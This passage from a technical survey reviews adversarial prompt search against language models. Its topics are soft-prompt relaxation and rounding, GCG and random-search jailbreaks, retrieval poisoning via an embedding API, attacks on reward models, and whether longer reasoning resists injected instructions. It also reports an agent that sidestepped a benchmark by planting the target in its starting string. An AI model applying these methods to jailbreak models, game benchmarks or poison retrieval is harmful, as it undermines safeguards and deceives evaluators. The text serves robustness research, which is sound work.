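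A soft prompt can also be converted without measuring distances. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a model that processes images and text describes a trained soft prompt in words, and the description then serves as a hard prompt. The model might produce a good description even without the soft prompt, so the study repeats the procedure without it and compares the results. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* notes that no dedicated translator model can yet convert soft prompts to hard ones reliably.

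### Projecting during the optimisation

An attacker can round throughout the search instead of once at the end. The obvious way is to take a gradient step from the current token and then move to the nearest token, but this can get stuck if the steps are too small. Suppose there are tokens at 0 and 1, the loss at position e is (e − 0.8)², and each step is 0.1 times the gradient. Starting from 0, the step leads to 0.16. The nearest token is still 0, so the optimiser returns to 0 and repeats the same step forever, even though the token at 1 has a loss of 0.04 instead of 0.64.

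PEZ, the method that Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced, avoids this by keeping a continuous vector in the background. At each step it does the following:

1. Find the token nearest to the continuous vector.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that token.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous vector, without moving it to the token.

In the example, the continuous vector moves from 0 to 0.16, 0.32, 0.48 and 0.64, where the nearest token becomes 1. Small steps now accumulate. Wen and colleagues took this idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. The vector doesn't settle, because the gradient at 1 moves it back by 0.04 per step until it crosses the midpoint and the cycle repeats. The optimiser spends four steps out of five on the better token, so it helps to record the best string so far.

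Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on classification, with GPT-2 Large as the model. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Task | No learned prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 80.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| News topics, 2 examples per topic | 58.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| News topics, 4 examples per topic | 58.3 | 74.2 | 79.9 |

PEZ achieved between 58% and 76% of the soft prompt's improvement. On film reviews, two methods that return to a token after every step did about as well as PEZ, scoring 87.6% and 88.3%. Getting stuck is therefore evidently less of a problem in practice than in the example, if one tunes the step size. Attacks are more demanding, and PEZ never produced its exact target in the tests by Zou and colleagues. It relies throughout on gradients, which are unreliable over the distances between tokens.

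A related approach keeps the soft prompt near the tokens. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on the distance between each vector and the average token embedding, and rounded to the nearest token at the end. They tested the attack on five open models with 200 harmful requests. By the stricter of their two criteria, it succeeded on 32% to 61% of the requests after rounding, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 25% for a soft-prompt attack without the penalty. Most of the embeddings in these models cluster around the average, so a vector that stays near it moves less when it is rounded. However, the average isn't itself a token, and being near it doesn't guarantee that a good token is close by.

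### Pushing the weights towards whole tokens

Attackers who optimise weights can add a penalty to the loss based on the weights' entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and largest when every token has an equal share. In the earlier example with tokens at −1 and +1, the even mixture has a loss of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. If the penalty is 1.5 times the entropy, the total is 1.04 for the mixture and 1 for a single token, so minimising the total favours a single token over the even mixture.

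The penalty doesn't help the optimiser choose the right token, and applying it too early can lock in a bad one. When a small weight ε moves from one token to another, the loss changes roughly in proportion to ε, but the entropy grows roughly in proportion to ε · ln(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small enough. Every string of whole tokens is therefore a local minimum of the penalised problem, however high its loss. If moving weight to a better token reduces the loss at a rate of 1 and the penalty is 0.1 times the entropy, the optimiser gets stuck only within about 0.0001 of a whole token. With a penalty ten times as strong, it can get stuck much further away. Attackers therefore usually start with a weak penalty and strengthen it gradually.

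*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a more direct penalty, which measures how far the weights are from the result of rounding each position to its largest-weight token. A later paper on the same method, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), keeps this penalty and controls entropy more strongly during the search.

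In 2024, Geisler and colleagues had already controlled entropy with the hard limit on squared weights described earlier. After each gradient step, their method moves the weights at every position to the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. This tends to eliminate small weights. For example, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The method then enforces the entropy limit, rounds to the token with the largest weight at each position, and measures the loss of the resulting string. It returns the best string from the whole run, so one bad rounding doesn't spoil the final result. In one example, the number of tokens with nonzero weight fell from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

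The limit on entropy contributed little. On Vicuna, the average loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Their attack succeeded on 87% of requests within a minute, compared with 40% for GBDA. Jacob Chacko and colleagues later measured a success rate of only 19% to 30% for Geisler and colleagues' attack on a newer version of Vicuna. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chacko and colleagues used different requests and had another model judge the replies, while Geisler and colleagues checked the replies for set phrases.

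Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used a gradually increasing entropy penalty against process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Developers use these grades to train other models. The attack looked for a string of tokens that would raise the grades of flawed solutions. The researchers optimised each string on eight solutions and then tested it on eight solutions to other problems:

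| Reward model | Score without the string | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens | Other problems, without → with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

For the smallest model, the relaxation clearly led to real tokens that worked, including on problems the optimiser had never seen. The search failed on the larger models, and its strings even lowered Qwen's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork-7B benefits from its size and that Qwen is protected because it scores a solution by its worst step, so raising one step's grade isn't enough. That may be right, but a failed search is weak evidence of robustness. If an optimiser meant to raise a score ends up well below its starting point, it has not found the best string. Small differences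 also mean little with only eight solutions per test.

### How much of an attack survives rounding

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, compared free vectors, mixtures and real tokens on the same model. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has a separate input channel through which an operator can steer its replies towards a concept. The attacker can't write to this channel but adds four soft tokens to the user's message, trying to remove the concept from the reply. Another model then scores how strongly the concept is present. For the first 20 concepts, the results were as follows:

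| What the attacker could choose | Steering that survived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors freely | 29% | 16–42% |
| Only the input embeddings freely | 77% | 66–88% |
| Mixtures of real tokens | 90% | 82–99% |
| The mixtures, rounded to real tokens | 99% | 92–107% |

A separate run over 50 concepts gave 28% for the attack with all vectors free. Rounding replaced each mixture with its highest-weighted token. The attack had essentially no effect after rounding, but most of the loss came earlier. Moving from free vectors to mixtures reduced the attack's effect by 61 percentage points, while rounding reduced it by only 9, and the intervals before and after rounding overlap.

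The large effect of free vectors also depends on an unusual feature of MANCELLE-3B. Each of its tokens selects 15 vectors, of which 14 go directly into later layers. The optimiser gave these 14 vectors values that no real token has: between 36% and 43% of their coordinates were outside the range of the whole vocabulary, compared with 0.8% for the input embeddings. The open models in the study lack this feature, so for a fair comparison Castillo and colleagues freed only the input embeddings and computed the other vectors from them. They also had a language model write ordinary text to remove the concept, with up to eight attempts. The next table gives the steering that survived each attack, averaged over 50 concepts:

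| Model and steering method | Free input embeddings | Mixtures | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, separate channel | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 45% | 51% | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 34% | 50% | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow such instructions | 33% | 33% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow concept labels | 36% | 42% | 73% |

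The mixture attack ran for 256 steps and the free attack for 64, because the researchers expected mixtures to be weaker. Extra steps made little difference to either attack on MANCELLE-3B, but attacks on several other models were still getting stronger when the optimisation stopped. Castillo and colleagues rounded the mixtures only for MANCELLE-3B, so the study doesn't show how much of the attack's effect on the other models would have remained after rounding.

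They describe soft prompts as setting an upper bound on what attacks with tokens can achieve. The results for Qwen and SmolLM3 contradict this, because ordinary text removed more of the steering than free vectors did. The best mixture is at least as good as the best string of the same length, but gradient descent may not find it, and the written text could be longer than four tokens. Its author could also practise on the test questions, while the soft prompts had to work on new ones. The written text also failed on MANCELLE-3B, which is better evidence of robustness than the failure of the rounded mixtures.

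### A token problem that rounds well

Relaxation and rounding can work extremely well on problems about tokens. Before training a language model, developers choose its vocabulary, and a good vocabulary splits text into as few tokens as possible. Finding the best one is NP-hard. Almost all developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a greedy method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (Tempus, Whittington and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the problem as an LP in which a vocabulary can contain, say, 0.4 of a token. For a collection of about 594,000 documents, the LP had 106 million variables, and a single graphics processor solved it in 3 to 15 minutes.

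They tried three rounding rules. One fills the vocabulary with the tokens that have the largest values, another first divides each value by the token's length, and the third keeps only tokens with a value of essentially 1. After rounding, an exact algorithm finds the best way to split the text with the chosen vocabulary. The LP's optimum is a lower bound on the number of tokens that any vocabulary can achieve, so the table shows how far each result could be from the best:

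| Vocabulary size | Largest values | Adjusted for length | Whole tokens only | BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.86% above the bound | 4.9% | 22.6% | 3.3% |
| 32,768 | 0.07% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 131,072 | 0.23% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The LP determined most of the tokens before rounding. Tokens with a value of 1 filled 66% of the places at the smallest size and 91% at the largest size in the table. The bound is subject to small numerical errors. For a vocabulary twice that size, one result was 0.003% below the bound, which would be impossible if the bound were exact.

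Prompt search lacks the features that make this work. The number of tokens in a text is a linear function of the choices in the LP, so a solver can find the global optimum and prove that it is optimal. In prompt search, the target loss depends on every layer of the language model, gradient descent on it has no such guarantee, and no exact algorithm exists for repairing a prompt after rounding. However, the BPE result shows that a simple greedy method can come within a few per cent of the optimum on an NP-hard problem.

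### When a rounded attack is near-optimal

Showing that an attack is near-optimal requires a lower bound on the loss of every string. As the previous section explained, gradient descent on a relaxation doesn't provide one. Suppose gradient descent finds a soft prompt with a loss of 2, and rounding it gives a string with a loss of 5. The best string might have a loss of 4.9, in which case the rounding was nearly perfect. But it might also have a loss of 0.5, if the optimiser missed a much better soft prompt.

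A probability can't exceed 1, so the target loss can't be below 0. This always gives a crude bound on how far an attack is from optimal, which is enough when the attack works very well. The strings that Geisler and colleagues found on Vicuna had an average loss of 0.078, so on average they were within 0.078 of the best possible loss. A string with that loss produces its target about 92% of the time. Skywork-1.5B's score also can't exceed 1, so the string that scored 0.954 was within 0.046 of the maximum. In these cases, a relaxation followed by rounding found near-optimal attacks, regardless of the size of the integrality gap.

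The crude bound is useless for attacks that do badly, such as those on Skywork-7B and MANCELLE-3B. A poor result could mean that no good string exists, that the optimiser got stuck, or that the rounding rule turned a good fractional prompt into a bad string. Geisler and colleagues remark that effective prompts made of real tokens seem much harder to find than relaxed ones, but this could be either because such prompts are rare or because the search method is weak.

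For very short prompts, one can test every possibility. Zhang and colleagues attacked with a single vector, and Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Testing each token on ten problems would take about 1.3 million evaluations and would show exactly how much worse the best token is than the vector. With two positions, the same test would take more than 160 billion evaluations.

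## How well direct search over tokens works

Checking every string is feasible only for prompts of one or two tokens, but an attacker who can detect progress can skip most strings. A combination lock with five wheels of ten digits has 100,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 50 tries are enough to open it. The difficulty of finding an adversarial prompt therefore depends both on the number of possible strings and on whether an attacker can recognise a partly successful string and improve it.

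### Recovering a prompt token by token

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) describes a search that recovers, one token at a time, a prompt that someone else typed into a known model. The searcher has obtained the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position of the prompt in some layer. The hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the searcher can try tokens in the first position until the state matches the observed one, keep that token, and move on to the second position. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, recovering n tokens takes at most n × |V| trials, although there are |V|ⁿ possible strings.

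The method only works if different prompts produce different states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in transformers with smooth components, they almost certainly do. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by finding weights that give the two prompts different final states, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set. They also made about 5 billion comparisons between real prompts and found no two with the same state.

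On GPT-2 small, the method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly. It took 28 seconds per prompt when it used gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and 65 minutes when it tried them in random order. PEZ, which adjusts the whole prompt at once, ran for 102 minutes per prompt and recovered nothing.

Someone who sees only the model's output can't work this way. The model computes its reply from the state at the last position, which depends on the whole prompt, so no observation can confirm the first token by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the final state identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to guess prompts from next-token probabilities. Exact recovery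 rose from 17% to 60% in the case that improved most.

The text of a reply alone gives even less information about the prompt, because many prompts can lead to the same reply. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate text backwards, from the reply to the prompt. Repeated sampling gives different prompts that all produce similar replies.

Even with full access to the model, an attacker looking for an adversarial prompt cannot take the shortcut of matching observed states, because nobody has yet run the prompt that would produce them. But any prompt that works will do, so the ambiguity that makes it hard to recover one particular prompt gives the attacker more solutions to find.

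### Swapping one token at a time

The attacker can still compare complete strings. Greedy coordinate search starts from any string, proposes changes to single tokens, computes the target loss for each proposal, and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. It then repeats this from the new string. The attacker can choose proposals at random or use the gradient with respect to the one-hot entries to shortlist them. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients in this way and has become the standard point of comparison.

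A string of 20 tokens has about 2 million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and any other 20-token string, including any with a low loss, is at most 20 swaps away. The difficulty is finding a series of swaps that each lower the loss, because the search gets stuck at any string that no single swap improves.

Suppose one random swap in 100 lowers the loss, and each helpful swap lowers it by 2%. Reducing the loss from 20 to 0.1 then takes about 260 improvements, or 26,000 evaluations. If only one swap in 100,000 helps, the same reduction takes 26 million evaluations. Only experiments can show which case is closer to the truth.

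Direct search did poorly in early experiments. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA, a coordinate search guided by gradients, on problems with known solutions, and it solved only 11.1%. The researchers chose outputs that about one string in a million would produce. With five free tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, each problem had about 3 × 10¹⁷ solutions, and a million random guesses would find at least one 63% of the time.

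The position of the adversarial tokens also mattered. Against a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not trained to refuse, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases when its tokens came after the user's question and in 2% when they came before it.

### What gradients add

Wang and colleagues prove that the token with the best gradient score is the best replacement if the loss is exactly linear. When it isn't, that token can be a very poor replacement. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 0.8)², and the current token is at 0. The gradient there is −1.6, so the linear estimate of the loss is −0.96 for a token at 1 and −7.36 for a token at 5. The token at 5 has the better estimate, but its true loss is 17.64, compared with 0.04 for the token at 1.

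Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens in real models, using 20 harmful requests and four positions in the adversarial string for each. They tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, ranked the tokens by their true loss, and compared this ranking with the gradient's. To score the match, they calculated the share of tokens in common between the top one, top two, top three and so on of both lists, then averaged these shares. The gradient ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, and a random ranking scored about 0.50. For image models, the equivalent figure is usually above 0.90. Wang and colleagues concluded that token gradients are only marginally better than random choice.

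The measure may understate how useful the gradients are. A random ranking scores 0.50 if all depths of the list count about equally, but a search uses only the top of the list. A ranking that put the right 32 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens first and shuffled the rest would be very useful to an attacker, yet it would score about 0.506, which is what the gradient ranking scored on Llama 2. The test therefore leaves open whether the gradient finds those tokens.

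Wang and colleagues' own attacks show that gradients can help. The table gives the share of 200 requests on which each search succeeded:

| Search | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps, 500 steps | 28.0% | 33.5% |
| Random swaps, 1,000 steps | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| Gradient shortlist (GCG), 500 steps | 53.5% | 44.5% |
| Gradient shortlist (GCG), 1,000 steps | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Random swaps with a warm start, 1,000 steps | 99.5% | 76.5% |

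A step with gradients takes 85% longer than one without, so the second and third rows take about the same time. With equal time, searching with gradients worked clearly better on Llama 2 and made little difference on Llama 3. On two less robust models, both kinds of search succeeded at least 98% of the time.

The warm start in the last row helped more than gradients did. Wang and colleagues retrained the model to refuse less and saved versions along the way. They attacked a weakened version first, then used the resulting string as the starting point for a less weakened one, and so on back to the original. On Llama 2, this raised the success rate of random swaps from 37.5% to 99.5%. Prompts that worked therefore existed in most of the cases where random swaps alone had failed, but the search hadn't found them. The swaps don't use gradients, but preparing the weakened versions requires the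 model's weights.

### Fourteen optimisers with equal computation

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different models, budgets and measures of success. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 optimisers under the same conditions on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. On each model, every optimiser attacked 15 harmful requests from three random starting points. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one run of the original GCG uses. They ranked the optimisers in every run by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

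The best method, a variant of GCG called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG, the standard search with gradients. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, was the best search without gradients, with an average rank of about 5. Differences of less than 1.48 ranks aren't statistically significant, so RAL did about as well as GCG. PAL ranked significantly better than RAL, which suggests that gradients help, although RAL also tested fewer candidates per step.

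HotFlip, the oldest method in the comparison, did significantly worse than all the others. It uses the gradient to choose each swap and never computes the candidates' loss. This suggests that gradients are useful for shortlisting swaps but poor for making the final choice, and that much of a search's success comes from testing the candidates on the model.

The two relaxation methods in the comparison, GBDA and PEZ, also ranked low. Two methods that build the string from left to right ranked low too, though they stopped after using less than a tenth of the computation allowed.

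The ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how harmful the models' replies were. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on embedding models, where the aim is to get a planted text retrieved, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.94. With a thirtieth of the computation, the correlation with the full-budget ranking fell to 0.58.

### Random search from a meaningless start

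In most of these attacks, the optimised tokens accompany a harmful request in ordinary language. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed the request, so the optimised string was the user's entire message. They started from a single character repeated 100 times and tried to make the model begin one of 50 harmful replies. They went through the positions in turn, tried a few random tokens at each, and kept the best one if it lowered the loss. They used no gradients and stopped after 100,000 evaluations.

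| Model | Success rate | Evaluations needed, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 | 28,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 | 33,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 | 35,000 |

Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token messages. The search tested fewer than one in 10⁴⁴⁵ of them and still usually succeeded. Rando and Vaiter found that the best of each handful of random token swaps usually left the loss close to its current value. So no single token was decisive, and the search could progress through many small improvements.

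These results show that local search can often find a sufficient attack from an arbitrary starting point, but not what share of all strings would work or whether the strings it found were near-optimal.

The success rates are also somewhat generous, because Rando and Vaiter counted the best reply that the target model gave during the search, as scored by a judge model. Still, that reply had to get full marks both for harmfulness and for fitting the intended opening.

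Rando and Vaiter conclude that their task is harder than an ordinary attack. They cite earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who combined a similar random search with a carefully written prompt and succeeded on every request with far fewer evaluations. But that success may be mostly due to the written prompt. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the same prompt on another model and found that it worked mainly because of the human-written part, not the optimised tokens.

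### How far the results are from the best possible

Nobody knows how low the target loss can go for harmful replies. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) uses a task where the minimum is known. The model has to output ten randomly chosen tokens, and the optimiser controls a 15-token string in a prompt that contains no other request. The string has room for the target and an instruction to repeat it, so a loss near zero is possible. The loss an optimiser reaches is therefore roughly its distance from the optimum.

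The researchers gave AI agents the code and results of 33 published optimisers and had them write better ones, testing each version under a fixed computing budget. They then tried the resulting algorithms on new targets. The table gives the average loss per target token for some of the methods:

| Optimiser | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
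| Random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| PEZ (relaxation) | 11.98 | 10.86 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| GBDA (relaxation) | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| ADC (relaxation) | 8.62 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Geisler and colleagues' method (relaxation) | 7.12 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Best published method after automatic tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| An agent's best design | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

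On Llama 3, GBDA and PEZ did little or no better than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of 11.8 per token. GCG did much better, but its loss of 3.55 per token adds up to 35.5 over the ten tokens of the target, so the whole target has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁶. The agent's design raised that probability to about 1 in 2,200 on Llama 3 and reached 7% on Qwen. On Llama 2 it was no better than GCG, and the lowest average loss any method reached was 3.05 per token, which is still very far from the optimum.

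One agent, GPT-5.5, found a near-optimal solution without improving the search. The string was longer than the target, so the agent put the target into the starting string. The average loss on new targets was 0.04 per token, or about a 67% chance of producing the whole target. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this from their main comparison because it wasn't a better optimiser. But it shows that token search can miss a lot, since the tuned optimisers didn't find a nearly perfect prompt that a person could have written by hand.

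Searches that do so badly here can still produce harmful replies, because those are an easier target than random tokens. Random tokens are unpredictable, so the string has to specify all ten. A harmful reply is ordinary text, in which each word makes the next easier to predict. If a model initially gives such a reply a probability of one in a billion, the reply's loss is about 21, while ten random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary would start at around 118. An attack also doesn't have to be near-optimal to succeed.

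The results also qualify Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that relaxation methods do worse than direct search. On average, ADC and the method of Geisler and colleagues did about as well as GCG, and the agents' best designs for this task build on ADC, which starts with broad mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them. GBDA and PEZ, the two relaxation methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, seem to be weak examples of the approach.

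The agents got most of their gains by combining published ideas and adjusting settings. Two agents based on different language models independently arrived at the same combination. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with the collection of earlier methods, reaching a best average loss of 0.12 per token on its training targets, compared with 2.12 without it. The agents' new algorithms also outperformed published ones against a safety filter and against models trained to resist injected instructions.

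Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. An attack that fails today may therefore succeed next year against the same model, so any estimate of how difficult the search is applies only to the optimisers available at the time.

### From open models to closed ones

The language models in these studies were all open, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Rando and Vaiter leave larger, better-defended and proprietary models to future work. Success on a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show that the same search would work on a closed frontier model, which may have stronger safety training and separate filters. A filter could probably detect the strings that Rando and Vaiter found, for example, because they are so unlike normal text.

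Limited access to the model is another obstacle. Neither RAL nor the search by Rando and Vaiter needs gradients, but both need the target loss, which an attacker can't measure through an ordinary chat window.

A model whose weights are secret can still be vulnerable if its interface returns output that an attacker can use to guide a search. Ben-Tov and Sharif used random search against one of OpenAI's embedding models, which returns a vector for any text. They used these vectors to compute how similar a planted text was to users' questions. They added ten optimised passages to a collection of 8 million, and for most new questions on the chosen topic, at least one planted passage appeared in the top ten results.

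## What the search costs and whether that cost is a safety margin

Token search often succeeds, so its difficulty can protect a model only by making attacks take a lot of work. That work is a safety margin only if it exceeds what attackers are willing to do, and continues to exceed it as their methods improve.

### The price of one run

Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each attack up to 3 × 10¹⁷ (about 2⁵⁸) arithmetic operations, and *Claudini* used the same limit for attacks on a safety filter. If we assume the attacker's processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, a run that reaches this limit takes 12.5 minutes and costs about 60 cents.

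A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if testing a key took only one operation, testing them all on the same processor would take about two million times the age of the universe. The key search takes at least 2⁷⁰ times as much work as the attack. If the price of computation halved every two years, it would take at least 140 years for the cost of the key search to fall to what the attack costs now.

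A 20-token prompt has about 2³³² possibilities, far more than the cryptographic key. But an attacker who can measure the target loss can improve on a partly successful prompt, whereas trying a wrong key reveals nothing about the right one.

The work factor also has to include failed runs. If each run has an independent 50% chance of success, seven runs have a 99% chance of at least one success and take about an hour and a half. The runs may not be independent, though, because some requests may fail on every run.

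The measured difficulty of the search also depends on what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged the content. Many of the replies just translated the request back into English. The same attack therefore needs about 36 times as many attempts per success under the second definition.

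### Measuring robustness by the attacker's computation

Tests of language models usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, even though one query can cost far more than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted success against the attacker's computation instead. They tested ten open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, against three attacks:

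- GCG, the standard token search with gradients
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure
- a set of fixed templates and encodings that the attacker applies to the request

Each attack could take up to ten steps. The researchers estimated the operations used by the target model, the attacker's model and a judge model, at about two operations per parameter for each token. GCG's steps are the most expensive because each one tests 128 candidate strings. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half the requests:

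| Target model | GCG | Rewriting (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, early stage of chat training | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Templates took the least compute of any attack on every model. An attacker can choose the easiest method, so making token search harder doesn't increase the work an attacker must do while templates still work. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed for GCG, a token-search method, rose 20-fold, but the compute needed for templates rose less than threefold. Part of the increase for GCG comes from running a model about 15 times as large, which also takes the developer more compute.

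Training didn't make every attack take more effort. The final version of Tulu 3 took less effort to attack than the earlier one. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B somewhat harder to attack with rewriting or templates, but much easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

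Ten steps is a very short run for GCG. By the paper's formula, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on an 8-billion-parameter model, less than 1% of the budget in the previous section's comparison. "Not reached" therefore doesn't mean a search of normal length would fail. The absolute figures look too low. By the same formula, one call to the judge takes about 30 trillion operations, more than the total of 8 trillion reported for templates on the smallest model. Counting the judge in full would narrow the relative gap between GCG and the attacks that use less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't test closed frontier models or attacks designed to defeat a particular defence.

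Developers can try to increase the computation an attacker needs by training a model on attacks against it, which is called adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, for a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for this training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually require more computation than defending.

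### Making the model reason for longer

A developer can also spend more computation on each reply. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects these models, using the company's o1-preview and o1-mini.

In many of the tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the passage or the number of attempts. More resources helped the attacker, but at any fixed level of resources the success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. Longer reasoning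 also protected a model that read web pages containing planted instructions, and in most settings it reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

More reasoning by the model gave little protection against an automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Much of the information requested has legitimate uses, so once the attacker removes the harmful intent from the request, the model's policy may allow an answer. If they are right, some of these successes aren't really failures of the model, though the attacker still gets the information.

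Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand without knowing how long it would reason. On average, they needed 11 attempts per successful prompt at the lowest reasoning setting, about 16 at the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. The highest setting roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is an improvement, but a determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

Zaremba and colleagues then let the attacker use soft prompts. They suggested that this test might give an upper bound on an attacker's success, since the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best hard one. Without restrictions, a few soft tokens soon succeeded almost every time, so the upper bound was near 100% and no use to a defender. The tokens' vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of normal embeddings.

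Zaremba and colleagues therefore limited the vectors to the average length of a token embedding. With this limit, more reasoning usually reduced the success rate, although attacks with enough soft tokens remained quite effective. These rates aren't upper bounds, because gradient descent may have missed better vectors, and the paper notes that the limit makes the optimisation harder. The limit also excludes every real token whose embedding is longer than average, so the soft-prompt attack didn't search some hard prompts.

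Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes a model reason less, and it worked especially well on o1-mini. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for an unusually long time, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

Later tests mostly confirm these mixed results. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, studied 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. If the attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because it had more chances to contain harmful material.

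McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, attacked models that accept images. Instructing the model to ignore text in the image protected against gradient-based attacks only if the model had already had adversarial training. For the model with the most such training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer a possible reason why reasoning helps little with harmful requests. In four open models, a simple classifier could usually predict whether the model would refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. They studied ordinary refusals, not optimised attacks.

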